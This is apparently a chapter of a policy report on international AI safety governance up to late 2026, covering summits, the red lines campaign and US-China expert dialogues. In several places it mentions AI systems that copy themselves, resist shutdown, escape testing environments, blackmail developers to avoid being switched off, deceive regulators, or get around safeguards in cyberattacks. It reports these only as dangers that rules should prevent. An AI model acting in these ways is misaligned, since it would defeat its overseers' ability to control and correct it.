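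In May 2017 the WannaCry ransomware infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. It cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million, even though Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier. Britain reorganised its response to cyberattacks, but little changed internationally because no organisation had the authority to lead. States had already worked out the relevant UN norms by 2015, so WannaCry at most reinforced them, although Wilkinson and colleagues suggest that it helped clarify what states should not do in cyberspace.

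COVID-19 caused more than 7 million officially recorded deaths, and estimates of total excess deaths run from 19 to 36 million. Governments blamed each other, competed for vaccines and argued about where the virus came from. The World Health Organization could not make them act together, and key parts of the later Pandemic Agreement are not binding.

Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that a crisis is most likely to produce lasting rules under four conditions. The table applies these conditions to their cases and to the events of autumn 2026.

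| Condition | Financial crisis | WannaCry | COVID-19 | AI incidents of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The problem is clear | Yes | Yes | Disputed | Partly: an American minister blamed the company's management |
| It harms all major powers alike | Yes | Partly | No: governments shifted the blame | No: the known victims were an American company and an Australian service |
| People trust the relevant experts | Yes | Yes | No | Probably, in cybersecurity |
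| A body is ready to coordinate | Yes | Only nationally | Too weak | Partly: the testing network has no crisis role |
| International result | New bodies and bank rules | Little | Little that lasted | Talks and statements, no binding rules |

The 2026 incidents most resemble WannaCry, so the theory would predict a modest result. Governments did agree on rather little. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that Trump and Xi ended their Washington summit without a formal AI agreement. This supports the theory more strongly than the three older cases do, because Wilkinson and colleagues drew their conditions from those cases.

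Even so, the two rivals started to cooperate without any incident that killed people. A first step therefore does not require a disaster, though binding rules might. Wilkinson and colleagues mention one agreement that countries reached without any obvious crisis, the 2016 amendment to the Montreal Protocol that phases down certain greenhouse gases. Negotiators had drafted it years earlier and adopted it once it became politically possible.

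Preparation matters on either view. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend draft treaties that governments can adapt quickly, with red lines agreed in advance. They also want formal crisis roles for the safety institutes, ways to shut a model down, and joint exercises. The September incident channel resembles the emergency back-channels they proposed in March. A permanent summit team could keep the draft treaties current and organise the exercises, so the Oxford Martin proposals would help governments prepare even if they could not make the powers agree.

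### A coalition of middle powers

If the two largest powers are the obstacle, other states could act together. This idea spread after Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, argued at Davos in January 2026 that democratic middle powers could together resist the breakdown of the world order (Emerson, 2026, *A 'Middle Power Coalition' and Why This Has Become a Global Necessity*). *The AI Governance Void* (2026), by GPD, a civil society group that attended the New Delhi summit, applies the idea to AI. It describes the summit as too broad for building a coalition and suggests concentrating on a few areas over two years, such as red lines, transparency and incident reporting.

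Middle powers have since done some of this. Britain and Canada agreed in October to share information on frontier risks and explore coordinated tests, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). The Paris Declaration on AI safety and security, a separate text from the 2025 summit statement, followed in November. The version published by the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) describes the risks of frontier models as "inherently global". Canada signed the declaration with other countries and with developers including Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere, according to Nichols's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).

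The companies' signatures matter because a coalition of middle powers has no direct authority over American developers. But a company can sign without following through, as Mistral did by not publishing its safety framework.

Sceptics doubt that middle powers have enough influence. Private investors put about $286 billion into American AI in 2025, and five American technology companies expect to spend more than $700 billion in 2026, much of it on AI infrastructure. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* concludes that no coalition could match such sums. This is a serious problem for plans to build a rival frontier model, but a smaller one for testing rules, which depend more on access to markets. Wilkinson and colleagues point out that middle powers can also offer neutral venues, cast deciding votes and control parts of the supply chain.

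The middle powers' unity is less certain. In June 2026, at a private G7 lunch that led to nothing binding, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind proposed an American-led alliance to set AI rules (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*). BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* notes that Carney reportedly agreed the United States could lead it. If the politician most associated with the middle-power idea accepts American leadership on AI, other governments may do the same.

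A coalition could keep frontier risk on the agenda and develop common tests while the United States and China disagree, but it could not by itself stop either country from building a dangerous system.

### Which explanations have the most support

The evidence supports the explanations in roughly this order:

1. **The design of the summits.** The subject followed the host's priorities each time, and the governments' most ambitious task lapsed without an owner.
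2. **Competition for investment.** It gives France a motive that predates Trump, and fits the retreat in Britain and the EU. The motive itself is an inference.
3. **The change of American government.** It came too late to set the Paris agenda, but it made a return to frontier risk much harder.
4. **Access before restraint.** It fits New Delhi well and the G7 not at all.
5. **Rivalry.** It limits what any summit can achieve, but was already intense when the series began.
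6. **Disagreement about the evidence.** The summits lost interest while the evidence was growing.

The first three causes probably worked together. France had reasons to prefer other subjects and was free to choose them, and the government best placed to object soon did not want to. The obstacles to a binding treaty would rank differently, with rivalry at or near the top.

Four summits are too few to establish how the explanations rank in importance. The host, the American president and the number of signatories all changed between Seoul and Paris, so nobody can isolate the effect of any one change. The first two explanations rank especially close together, because a host's freedom matters only if the host wants to use it.

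The Geneva summit in 2027 will offer a slightly clearer test, since Trump will still be president and only the host will have changed. If Switzerland restores frontier risk to the main text and the United States signs, the host's choice will look decisive, but if Switzerland tries and the United States refuses, the American government will look like the larger obstacle.

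## Civil society campaigns: access to the summits and the call for red lines

Each summit's host chooses the guests and the subject, so campaign groups, charities, trade unions and academics have had to seek access each time. They have gained more access since Bletchley Park, but mostly to panels and side events, and much less to the drafting of declarations. In September 2025 a coalition of them instead used a United Nations meeting to ask governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026.

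### Who got into the summits

Britain kept the Bletchley Park summit small and gave civil society few places. More than 100 organisations and individuals, including the Trades Union Congress, complained in an open letter to Rishi Sunak that the summit had marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI. At the Seoul summit, ministers planned to involve civil society in their work on thresholds of severe risk, but that work seems to have lapsed.

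France involved outsiders earlier, through a steering committee and working groups, but Hickok and colleagues found that these had uneven influence and that access to the main summit was restricted. India went furthest, setting up working groups and expert groups, putting civil society sessions on the main programme and letting the general public attend. Hickok and colleagues' organisations helped run one side event, which drew more than 400 people. But the organisers kept civil society out on the day the prime minister spoke to heads of state and company executives.

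Hickok and colleagues describe a "participation paradox" in which hosts increasingly invite groups to speak but largely exclude them from setting the agenda and making decisions. The summits also have no standard way of receiving proposals, so it is hard for a group to find out what happened to the ones it submitted. Hickok and colleagues want governments, companies and civil society to deliberate in the same sessions. They work for organisations that would gain from this, and they describe how the process works without counting the proposals that succeeded.

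None of the hosts seems to have answered the criticism directly. They could reasonably say that only governments can commit governments, and that a meeting of heads of state needs tight security. At least one non-governmental group did influence the text in New Delhi. Carnegie India, a think tank, advised the working group behind the Global AI Impact Commons, which ended up in the declaration. But the host already wanted the Commons, and groups that wanted thresholds for frontier models had no similar opportunity.

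### The consultation before Paris and the survey after it

Before the Paris summit, the civic technology company Make.org, the university Sciences Po and two other French bodies consulted more than 11,000 citizens and 200 expert organisations. The main concerns included risk thresholds, holding companies to their promises and a role for civil society, according to *10 AI Governance Priorities* (Jeanmaire, Galissaire and colleagues, 2025).

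Little of this reached the Paris statement. The signatories set no thresholds and did not arrange for anyone to check whether companies kept their promises. They did endorse an open and inclusive approach to AI, but France had wanted that anyway.

The consultation was separate from a later survey in which civil society groups ranked binding red lines first. The survey began on 15 February 2025, four days after the summit ended, so it could not have influenced the Paris text. At a side event on the summit's last day, 61 participants had used a polling platform to propose ways of filling gaps in AI governance. Renaissance Numérique, a French think tank, and The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, reduced the proposals to ten, which 44 organisations then ranked in the survey. Each proposal's score is its average across all the organisations, with ten points for a first place, nine for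 a second, and so on.

| Proposal | Score |
|---|---|
| Binding red lines for certain high-risk or uncontrollable systems | 7.25 |
| Independent audits, with penalties for breaking safety commitments | 6.52 |
| Plans for managing a crisis | 5.98 |
| Protection for whistleblowers | 5.27 |
| A strong role for civil society | 4.73 |
| Support for the network of safety institutes | 4.36 |
| Regular independent scientific reports | 4.21 |
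| Large "AI for Good" projects | 3.77 |
| Sustainability, equity and labour protections | 3.57 |
| Regular high-level summits | 3.16 |

Jeanmaire and colleagues overstate the result when they describe "overwhelming consensus" on legally binding measures. The proposal scored 7.25, which is what it would get if every organisation ranked it and its average position was between third and fourth. The scores add up to about 49, not the 55 they would reach if every organisation had ranked all ten proposals, so some respondents must have left several blank.

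The proposal's wording probably also won red lines support. It covered systems that are "high-risk or uncontrollable" and incompatible with human rights, so a group opposed to police facial recognition and one worried about losing control of AI could both rank it first. Although respondents were anonymous and The Future Society, which helped to run the survey, led a campaign for red lines seven months later, the results give a fair idea of what these organisations wanted, and they ranked holding more summits last.

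### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

Maria Ressa, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate who now co-chairs the UN scientific panel, announced the campaign on 22 September 2025 at a UN meeting for its 80th anniversary, according to a press release from the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA, 2025). CeSIA and The Future Society manage the campaign.

The Global Call for AI Red Lines launched with the support of more than 200 prominent people and 50 organisations. By mid-2026 its website listed over 300 people and 90 organisations. The signatories include 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or the Turing Award (computing's highest honour) and 11 former heads of state or ministers. Several work at companies that would have to follow the rules, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief information security officer, Jason Clinton.

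The campaign also has unusually strong Chinese support for one that started in the West. Andrew Yao and Xue Lan of Tsinghua University signed, as did the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. The developer Z.ai signed too, although it had still not published the safety framework it promised in Seoul, which suggests that companies find it easier to sign a call for binding rules than to follow voluntary ones.

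In a short text, the campaign asks governments for an agreement on red lines that is "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms" by the end of 2026. On its website, it adds that a future treaty should have a list of prohibitions, a way to verify compliance and an independent body to oversee it. It also gives ten examples of possible red lines. Six limit what people may do with AI, such as letting it decide on a nuclear launch, using it for mass surveillance or deploying it to manipulate children. The other four limit what AI systems may be capable of, such as copying themselves without permission or continuing to run when humans have lost control and try to shut them down.

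The organisers do not endorse any of these examples, because they think scientists and diplomats should settle the definitions. Critics objected that a call for red lines should specify them. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who directs CeSIA, replied in an online discussion that the examples were on the website, but agreed that some possible red lines were "pretty useless" and that some might even be harmful.

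The critics have a point, because most of the difficulty is in defining the red lines. One example would forbid systems "capable of" replicating themselves without human authorisation. A model might know how to copy itself but lack the passwords to do so. If the skill alone breaks the rule, some models that companies already sell could be illegal. If the model must also have the opportunity, the rule becomes a computer security rule, and inspectors would have to examine each company's systems as well as its models. But a coalition this broad might never have formed around a precise text, and the organisers needed governments to start talking before anyone could negotiate details.

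### How far up the ladder the campaign got

The organisers set out a route to an agreement, which makes it possible to compare their plan with events.

| What the organisers proposed | What had happened by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Willing countries raise red lines in the G7, the G20 and BRICS | G7 leaders mainly discussed protecting children |
| The UN scientific panel publishes a brief on verifiable red lines | Its first report made no policy recommendations |
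| The New Delhi summit endorses some initial red lines | The declaration did not use the word "risk" |
| The July UN dialogue lists red lines in its outcome document | The co-chairs' four points of agreement included none |
| A General Assembly resolution or a joint ministerial statement opens the way to treaty talks by the end of 2026 | No sign of either |

Even if every step had worked, the plan would have missed the campaign's own deadline. The call is for a working agreement with enforcement by the end of 2026, but the plan's last step only starts negotiations.

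The campaign did better at getting its idea discussed. On 7 September 2026 the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, Volker Türk, asked the countries that host AI development or belong to its supply chains to agree on international red lines. He suggested where one might lie, saying that AI that escapes its testing environment, or blackmails developers to avoid being switched off, "is AI that is too powerful" (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*). His call is very close to the campaign's demand, though a UN official cannot negotiate for any state.

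The leaders' call for mandatory testing, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), followed two weeks later. The first version had signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission, and others joined over the following days. The signatories asked UN members to "explore" an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". The campaign had also proposed an international verification body, but it wanted rules against crossing its red lines, whereas the leaders proposed that states meet when a threshold is crossed.

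The campaign plausibly helped, but this is difficult to show. The timing fits, since the campaign had started a year earlier. The organisers also report that officials from Canada, Denmark, Singapore and the EU came to their workshops, and leaders from all four signed. However, governments that send someone to a workshop on red lines are probably already interested. The leaders cited AI systems that had recently got around safeguards and broken into real systems, as well as warnings from scientists and executives. After the attack on Hugging Face that summer, they might well have issued the same text without any campaign.

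The organisers' account is not reliable here. They report that the same six areas of risk, from weapons of mass destruction to children's safety, came up "independently" at every workshop, although they convened the workshops themselves. They also name US Vice President Vance among the politicians who have supported binding international guardrails, which is hard to reconcile with his speech in Paris.

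Some later promises resemble the campaign's examples. In the Paris Declaration on AI safety and security of November 2026, developers committed to mechanisms that can shut down their models, including during training, according to the text from the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs, but did not specify what would oblige a company to use them. Dozens of countries signed a separate declaration that month on protecting children from AI, as The National reported in *UAE joins French AI safety declaration to protect children* (2026). Neither promise can confidently be credited to the campaign, because the companies had already accepted in Seoul that they might have to stop development, and G7 leaders had taken up children's safety in June.

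The campaign has therefore reached the first step of the ladder, agenda-setting, at least in the UN's political debates. There is only a weak case that it has reached the second, which requires an agreed text to include a network's wording or idea.

### Whether governments will miss the deadline

Governments will almost certainly miss the deadline. At the General Assembly in September, President Trump dismissed international control of AI as a "globalist scheme" that the United States would not accept, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). Treaty negotiations on frontier AI have not begun, and a General Assembly resolution in the last weeks of December could do little more than invite states to start them.

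The UN's timetable is longer than the campaign's. On 23 November, at a special summit on AI safety in Barbados, António Guterres asked member states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). That would be almost eleven months after the campaign's deadline, and a risk-management framework need not prohibit anything. The next day Guterres told the Security Council that countries should agree on "common baselines for frontier AI systems" and common ways to verify risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). These are the basic elements of a red line, and Guterres was still asking for them a month before the campaign's deadline for having red lines in force.

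Missing the deadline doesn't make the campaign a failure, because an early date can help create urgency and fifteen months would have been extraordinarily fast for a treaty with enforcement. But deadlines lose their force if campaigners quietly replace them. In September 2026 the organisers referred to the original date and asked governments to open negotiations "now", without setting a new date.

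### The statement against superintelligence

In October 2025, a month after the red lines campaign began, the Future of Life Institute published a statement with a simpler demand. Its signatories called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support.

The two campaigns share some well-known supporters, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, but recruited differently. Anyone could sign the superintelligence statement, and more than 100,000 people did. The red lines organisers review each signature and invite only people and organisations "of significant standing or achievement". The superintelligence campaign can use its signatures to show politicians that voters care, while the red lines campaign can get former presidents and Nobel laureates into a meeting with diplomats.

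The superintelligence statement was also clearer about what should stop, but it gave no timetable and no route through the UN. Its large following has not led to a ban. The leaders who signed the September call wanted frontier AI under human control but did not propose banning any kind of system. They also did not adopt the statement's central idea, that the public should have to consent before superintelligence is developed.

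The campaigns have since moved closer together. On 24 September 2026 CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect, which organises meetings between governments and AI experts, asked governments to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems make AI more capable. The Future of Life Institute also signed. AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) proposes that governments turn the limits companies have set for themselves into one common threshold that outsiders verify. The organisers of the call for red lines, who had declined to choose a specific line a year earlier, had now proposed one.

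The Future of Life Institute also wants countries to act without waiting for a treaty. Its president, Anthony Aguirre, called for each country to license AI developers, make executives criminally liable for serious harm and bar companies that fail basic safety requirements from its market (Aguirre, 2026, *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*). Countries could do this without American or Chinese consent, though a small country that excluded the leading developers would mostly hurt itself.

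### Industry's advantage

Companies have had better access to governments than campaigners have. Three company heads briefed the Security Council in September 2026, but no campaign group is known to have done so. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei were among the roughly 50 people President Macron gathered, mostly by video, for the Paris declaration in November. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists ten companies as signatories, along with four civil society groups: AI Safety Connect, SaferAI, Bengio's research organisation LawZero and the French think tank Ifri.

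The declaration was weaker than what the organisers of the red lines campaign had asked for six weeks earlier. They wanted auditors, not companies, to decide what to test and to be free to publish the findings. In the declaration, developers agreed to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The organisers also wanted governments to set up an international response to serious incidents, with ways to shut systems down, but the signatories agreed to explore whether a "cooperation mechanism would help". Nothing on record shows that companies asked for these qualifications, but the text had to be one they would sign, and no campaign group had comparable bargaining power.

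Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that CeSIA thought the declaration lacks teeth. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign. AI Safety Connect did, although it had joined CeSIA in asking for much more. Both positions are reasonable, because a group that signs keeps its access and may improve the next draft, while one that refuses can say plainly what is missing. The text improved in at least one small way. The first published version called for urgent results on transparency, incident reporting and risk management, and the version on the Dutch government's website a day later added verification. It is unclear who asked for the addition.

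### Money and dependence on a few countries

Campaigning across three continents is expensive. The Future of Life Institute, which describes itself as the world's largest AI think tank, has a little over 35 full-time staff. The red lines website lists organisers and signatories but no budget or donors, so outsiders cannot judge how secure the campaign's funding is or whether donors influence its priorities. Hickok and colleagues point out that late decisions about who will host the next summit make it hard for groups to plan and pay for their work. They expect fewer groups from the Global Majority to reach the Geneva summit unless there is a special effort to include them.

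The red lines campaign held its first six workshops in New York, London, Singapore, New Delhi and Paris. Groups from Nigeria, The Gambia, Nepal and Bangladesh have signed, but none of the workshops took place in Africa, Latin America or China.

The campaign also depends on a handful of governments for political openings. Finland and Norway led the September call, and France used its G7 presidency to promote AI safety. The organisers had hoped the G7 would start the process, but the United States, which rejects global governance of AI, takes over the presidency in January 2027.

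### Present harms and future ones

Some groups work mainly on harms that AI already causes, such as surveillance, discrimination and lost jobs, and they often suspect that talk of catastrophe distracts from people who need help now. Others worry most about systems that nobody can control, and they fear that a long list of grievances will draw attention away from the one danger that might be irreversible.

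Red lines can appeal to both. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the American military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government cut ties with the company. GPD, which mostly works on human rights, saw this as showing what can happen without agreed red lines. Both of Anthropic's limits resemble examples on the campaign's website. A company that sets such a limit alone can lose the contract to a competitor, which would not happen if the limit applied to everyone.

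Other alliances have formed in the United States. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (March 2026) has the support of the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and Christian organisations, alongside PauseAI and the Future of Life Institute.

The alliance is easiest to maintain while the demand stays general. Four days after it appeared, the September statement on self-improvement had the support of 22 organisations, many of them specialists in AI safety. The broader red lines campaign had over 90, including media, child-protection and digital-rights groups. The gap may narrow, since four days is a short time to collect signatures. Some groups also want to go much further. The Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium* records a demand to halt frontier AI altogether. Governments that want to do little can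 point to the differences between a moratorium, a ban on superintelligence, a limit on self-improvement and a list of red lines still to be written.

### Whether campaigns weakened when governments stopped listening

Campaigning by non-governmental groups grew after the Paris summit in February 2025. The red lines campaign, the superintelligence statement and the Pro-Human declaration all began after the summit, and the red lines campaign gained about 100 prominent supporters and 40 organisations in its first ten months. This growth contradicts one account of these years, in which non-governmental groups faded once governments and companies lost interest in safety.

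The groups lost influence over the summits. The New Delhi Declaration included nothing on red lines, even though the campaign's organisers had met Indian officials and held a workshop during the summit. Companies also loosened their promises to pause while some of their senior staff were signing calls for binding limits.

Governments became more receptive in September 2026, after AI agents attacked Hugging Face. By then the campaigns already had draft demands, a list of supporters and contacts in more than twenty governments, although they had not caused the change.

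## Scientists' networks and unofficial talks between countries

For two years after May 2024, American and Chinese officials held no formal talks on AI risk, but experts from the two countries kept meeting. Kimmel reports in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* that Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, counts twelve unofficial dialogues between China and the West. Most participants are scientists, former officials or think-tank researchers. They work less publicly than the red lines campaigners, although some people belong to both groups.

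Governments can easily break off official contact. China suspended several dialogues after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022. The next year the Chinese military did not take the American defence secretary's call about a spy balloon. When official contact stops, experts can keep comparing what models can do and which safeguards fail. They can also test proposals, because governments keep what David Edelman, a former American official, called "total deniability" in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026). A government can adopt an idea, use part of it or reject it. Participants who know ministers or company heads can then tell them what the other side might accept.

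### The dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua

The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy have run a dialogue on AI and national security since October 2019. The Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation have funded it, and the teams usually meet in neutral countries, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*. *Dialogue turns spotlight on human-centered AI use* (Xu, 2025) reports that Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official who leads the American side, counted eleven rounds by January 2025.

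Some of the work is very basic. In Munich in February 2024, the teams discussed six terms, including "autonomous weapons systems" and "lethality". They compared the definitions that each government's agencies had already published, but did not try to write shared ones. A ban on autonomous weapons would achieve little if one government applied it to any weapon that picks its own targets and the other applied it only to weapons that nobody can switch off. The teams published their glossary that August.

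They also agreed that humans must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons. In 2026 they discussed the misuse of AI by terrorists and criminals. In *AI risks from non-state actors*, Chan proposed common safety guidelines, so that attackers could not choose whichever country's models had the weakest safeguards. Chan also wanted the two governments to share information about people who had tried to misuse models, and to set up emergency hotlines. Qi Haotian, from the Chinese side, broadly agreed but preferred small steps on specific dangers. Michael O'Hanlon of Brookings doubted that such measures would be enough while the major powers were using the same technologies against each other.

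### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Zhang Ya-Qin started the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) in 2023. The Safe AI Forum, a non-profit, organises the meetings. Much of the forum's known funding is American. Open Philanthropy's *Safe AI Forum Operating Expenses* records two grants to the forum totalling $1,167,513, and the Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists $450,000 for the dialogues in 2025 and 2026.

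The table is based on the group's own accounts in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* and on the London statement, which Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) reproduces in full.

| Meeting | Some of the signatories | Main demands |
|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, near Oxford, October 2023 | The four founders, Max Tegmark | Coordinated research and policy to prevent unacceptable risks |
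| Beijing, March 2024 | Geoffrey Hinton, former vice foreign minister Fu Ying, the head of Zhipu AI | Five red lines, registration of large models, a third of AI research budgets for safety |
| Venice, September 2024 | Hinton, former Irish president Mary Robinson, a Singaporean official | Emergency plans, proof of safety before release, research on verification |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Hinton, Fu Ying, an Anthropic researcher | Mandatory safety checks, verifiable red lines, systems designed to be safe from the start |
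| London, April 2026 | The four founders | Joint prevention of AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse |

The scientists' first statement was general, but they were much more specific in Beijing. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) rules out systems that copy or improve themselves without human approval, seek undue power, help design weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on their own, or consistently mislead their designers or regulators about any of these abilities. Under its proposals, countries would lose access to global markets if an international audit found their rules too weak.

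In Venice, the scientists worked on enforcement. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) proposes early-warning thresholds set below the red lines. A developer whose model crossed a threshold would have to submit a safety case, a quantitative argument strong enough to convince other scientists that the design is safe. An international body would coordinate national authorities and could eventually check their work.

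The Shanghai statement was mostly about evidence that existing systems deceive the people who control them. The London statement shifted the focus to people who misuse AI. The scientists predicted that groups with minimal resources would gain some state-level cyberattack abilities within a year. They called for tests and delayed releases under "a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone", and for mandatory screening of DNA orders. The statement does not mention "red lines" or propose a new international body, but would have each leading country build its own capacity to test models.

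The London demands are still ambitious, but they fit more easily with what the American and Chinese governments already want, since neither would benefit if terrorists obtained a pathogen. The scientists may have narrowed their demands for that reason, or because models had become so much better at hacking. They still warned about loss of control, but as a longer-term danger.

### The Singapore Consensus

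Singapore's government took a less political approach and asked scientists which safety problems most need research. More than 100 people from 11 countries met in April 2025. They produced *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) by combining existing research agendas and revising the result after several rounds of comments. The document covers how to assess risks, build trustworthy systems and control them after release.

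A second meeting, in May 2026, led to an updated version, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), with contributors from 13 countries. It adds a fourth area, society's resilience when prevention fails, and a companion report on managing AI agents. One priority is the "uplift study", which measures how much a model increases a would-be attacker's abilities, for instance by comparing novices who have a model's help with novices who have only the internet. The contributors want such studies paired with practical thresholds for unacceptable risk, which ministers left unfinished after Seoul.

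Rivals can cooperate on testing AI for danger because knowing how to do it gives a company or country little competitive advantage. American and Chinese researchers already work together more than researchers from any other two countries, according to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025). But research is only part of the problem. Casper and Mindermann concede that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives to use them.

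### What reached governments

Direct contact with officials is well documented. The Beijing scientists presented their red lines to senior Chinese officials, who, according to the organisers, "expressed enthusiasm". The Shanghai group also met senior officials. Staff from government bodies in Britain, the EU, India, Japan, South Korea and China contributed to the 2026 Singapore text, and a Singaporean government agency helped run the process. The list of contributors includes no current American official.

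It is much harder to show that an idea passed from one of these meetings into a government text. The closest match in wording is between the Beijing and Seoul statements. In March 2024 the scientists in Beijing wrote that no system should copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". Ten weeks later the ministers in Seoul listed a model that replicates "without explicit human approval or permission" among severe risks, and they also mentioned deception. The similarity is striking and the timing fits, but neither shows that the ministers drew on the Beijing statement. METR had been studying self-replication since 2023, and no public draft or official's account connects the two texts.

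The link to the nuclear agreement is also uncertain. Brookings published the two teams' view on human control before the official Geneva talks of May 2024, and Biden and Xi agreed on the same principle that November. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) says the dialogue "helped lay the groundwork" for Geneva, but cites no document or witness. The United States had already adopted the principle for its own weapons in 2022. Ryan Hass, who takes part in the Brookings dialogue, called the official talks "shambolic" because the two sides arrived with different expectations of the agenda.

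The incident channel of September 2026 looks like a success for the same dialogue. Chan had proposed a hotline before the presidents met in May. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* quotes Xiao Qian of Tsinghua calling on 12 May for "communication mechanisms for AI-related incidents", which is almost exactly what the governments later agreed on.

Officials gave a different explanation in *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). They said alarm in Washington and Beijing over Mythos, a powerful new Anthropic model, had prompted quiet discussions about reviving talks on an emergency channel. The word "reviving" suggests that officials had considered a channel before. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, recalled urging the incoming Trump team to continue the earlier talks. The experts may have made the idea more familiar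 and worked out some of its uses, but no official has publicly credited them.

These groups have most clearly succeeded in keeping rivals in contact, the last step on the ladder of influence. The Brookings dialogue continued through a pandemic, three American presidencies and the two-year gap in official talks.

### What Pugwash achieved

Supporters of these meetings often draw comparisons with the Cold War, as the Beijing scientists did in their statement. The main precedent is the Pugwash conferences, which brought Soviet and Western scientists together from 1957 to discuss nuclear weapons. Matthew Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999) uses Soviet records and interviews to trace the conferences' influence.

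In the early 1960s, talks on banning nuclear tests were stuck on verification. The United States wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors, and the Soviet Union feared spying. At a Pugwash meeting in London in September 1962, scientists from both sides suggested placing sealed, automatic earthquake detectors on each other's territory. That December, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered President Kennedy three such stations in a letter that mentioned the idea came from the London meeting. Yet the two governments could not agree on how many inspections to allow, and the 1963 treaty did not cover underground tests or include the detectors. No AI dialogue has as clear a documented influence on a government's position.

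The scientists needed longer to influence policy on missile defence. In 1964 American participants argued that defences would push the other side to build more missiles. Soviet officials were not convinced, and in 1967 Premier Alexei Kosygin still defended such systems to President Johnson as a way of saving lives. In 1972 the two countries signed a treaty that strictly limited them. Evangelista credits repeated meetings between scientists with helping to change Soviet thinking. The political scientist Emanuel Adler, in *The Emergence of Cooperation* (1992), puts more weight on the American experts who developed the theory of arms control and spread it abroad. Both governments also had other reasons to limit the systems, which were expensive and unreliable.

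Evangelista found that access to leaders mattered a great deal but worked differently in the Soviet Union and the United States. Few Soviet scientists could reach top leaders, but a leader they persuaded could act quickly. American scientists could reach officials more easily, but so could their opponents, who could block a policy. The scientists also needed a receptive leader, and they achieved more under Khrushchev and Mikhail Gorbachev than in much of the period between them.

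China today is closer to the Soviet case, because its scientists can reach the leadership. According to *Special Edition*, a newsletter on the 2025 World AI Conference, the scientist Zheng Nanning briefed the Politburo on AI in April of that year and publicly warned in July about losing control of self-improving systems. However, nothing shows that he was passing on ideas from an international dialogue.

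One large difference from nuclear weapons is that companies, rather than governments, own most frontier models. IDAIS has therefore invited people from companies, including Zhipu's chief executive, but their signatures do not bind the companies.

### How far to trust the results

Critics suspect that these meetings attract people who already agree. Kimmel, a former American diplomat, asked seven former US officials and six people involved in unofficial talks to rate twelve topics for a government dialogue. Both groups thought cooperation would be valuable. The former officials saw a better-than-even chance of progress on only two topics, nuclear risk and using AI to fix flaws in open-source software, while those involved in unofficial talks were more optimistic about nearly every topic. The sample was tiny and consisted mostly of Kimmel's own contacts, but the result is plausible. The networks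 also overlap, as all four IDAIS founders sit on the Singapore Consensus's steering committee, so similar conclusions from the two groups are not independent confirmation.

Edelman answers that the Brookings talks depend on "mutual interest", not trust, and participants do disagree in print. People who already accept the danger can also work out details that sceptics would never get to. But they still have to persuade the sceptics at home, and a joint statement does little to help with that.

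Another objection is that Chinese participants are not independent of the state. For *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh led a group that included people from Chinese state media and government-linked institutes as well as foreign academics. The report calls for a system centred on the United Nations and criticises export controls, both familiar positions of the Chinese government. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh have both signed IDAIS statements. Agreement with such participants is weak evidence of what Chinese scientists would say if they could speak freely.

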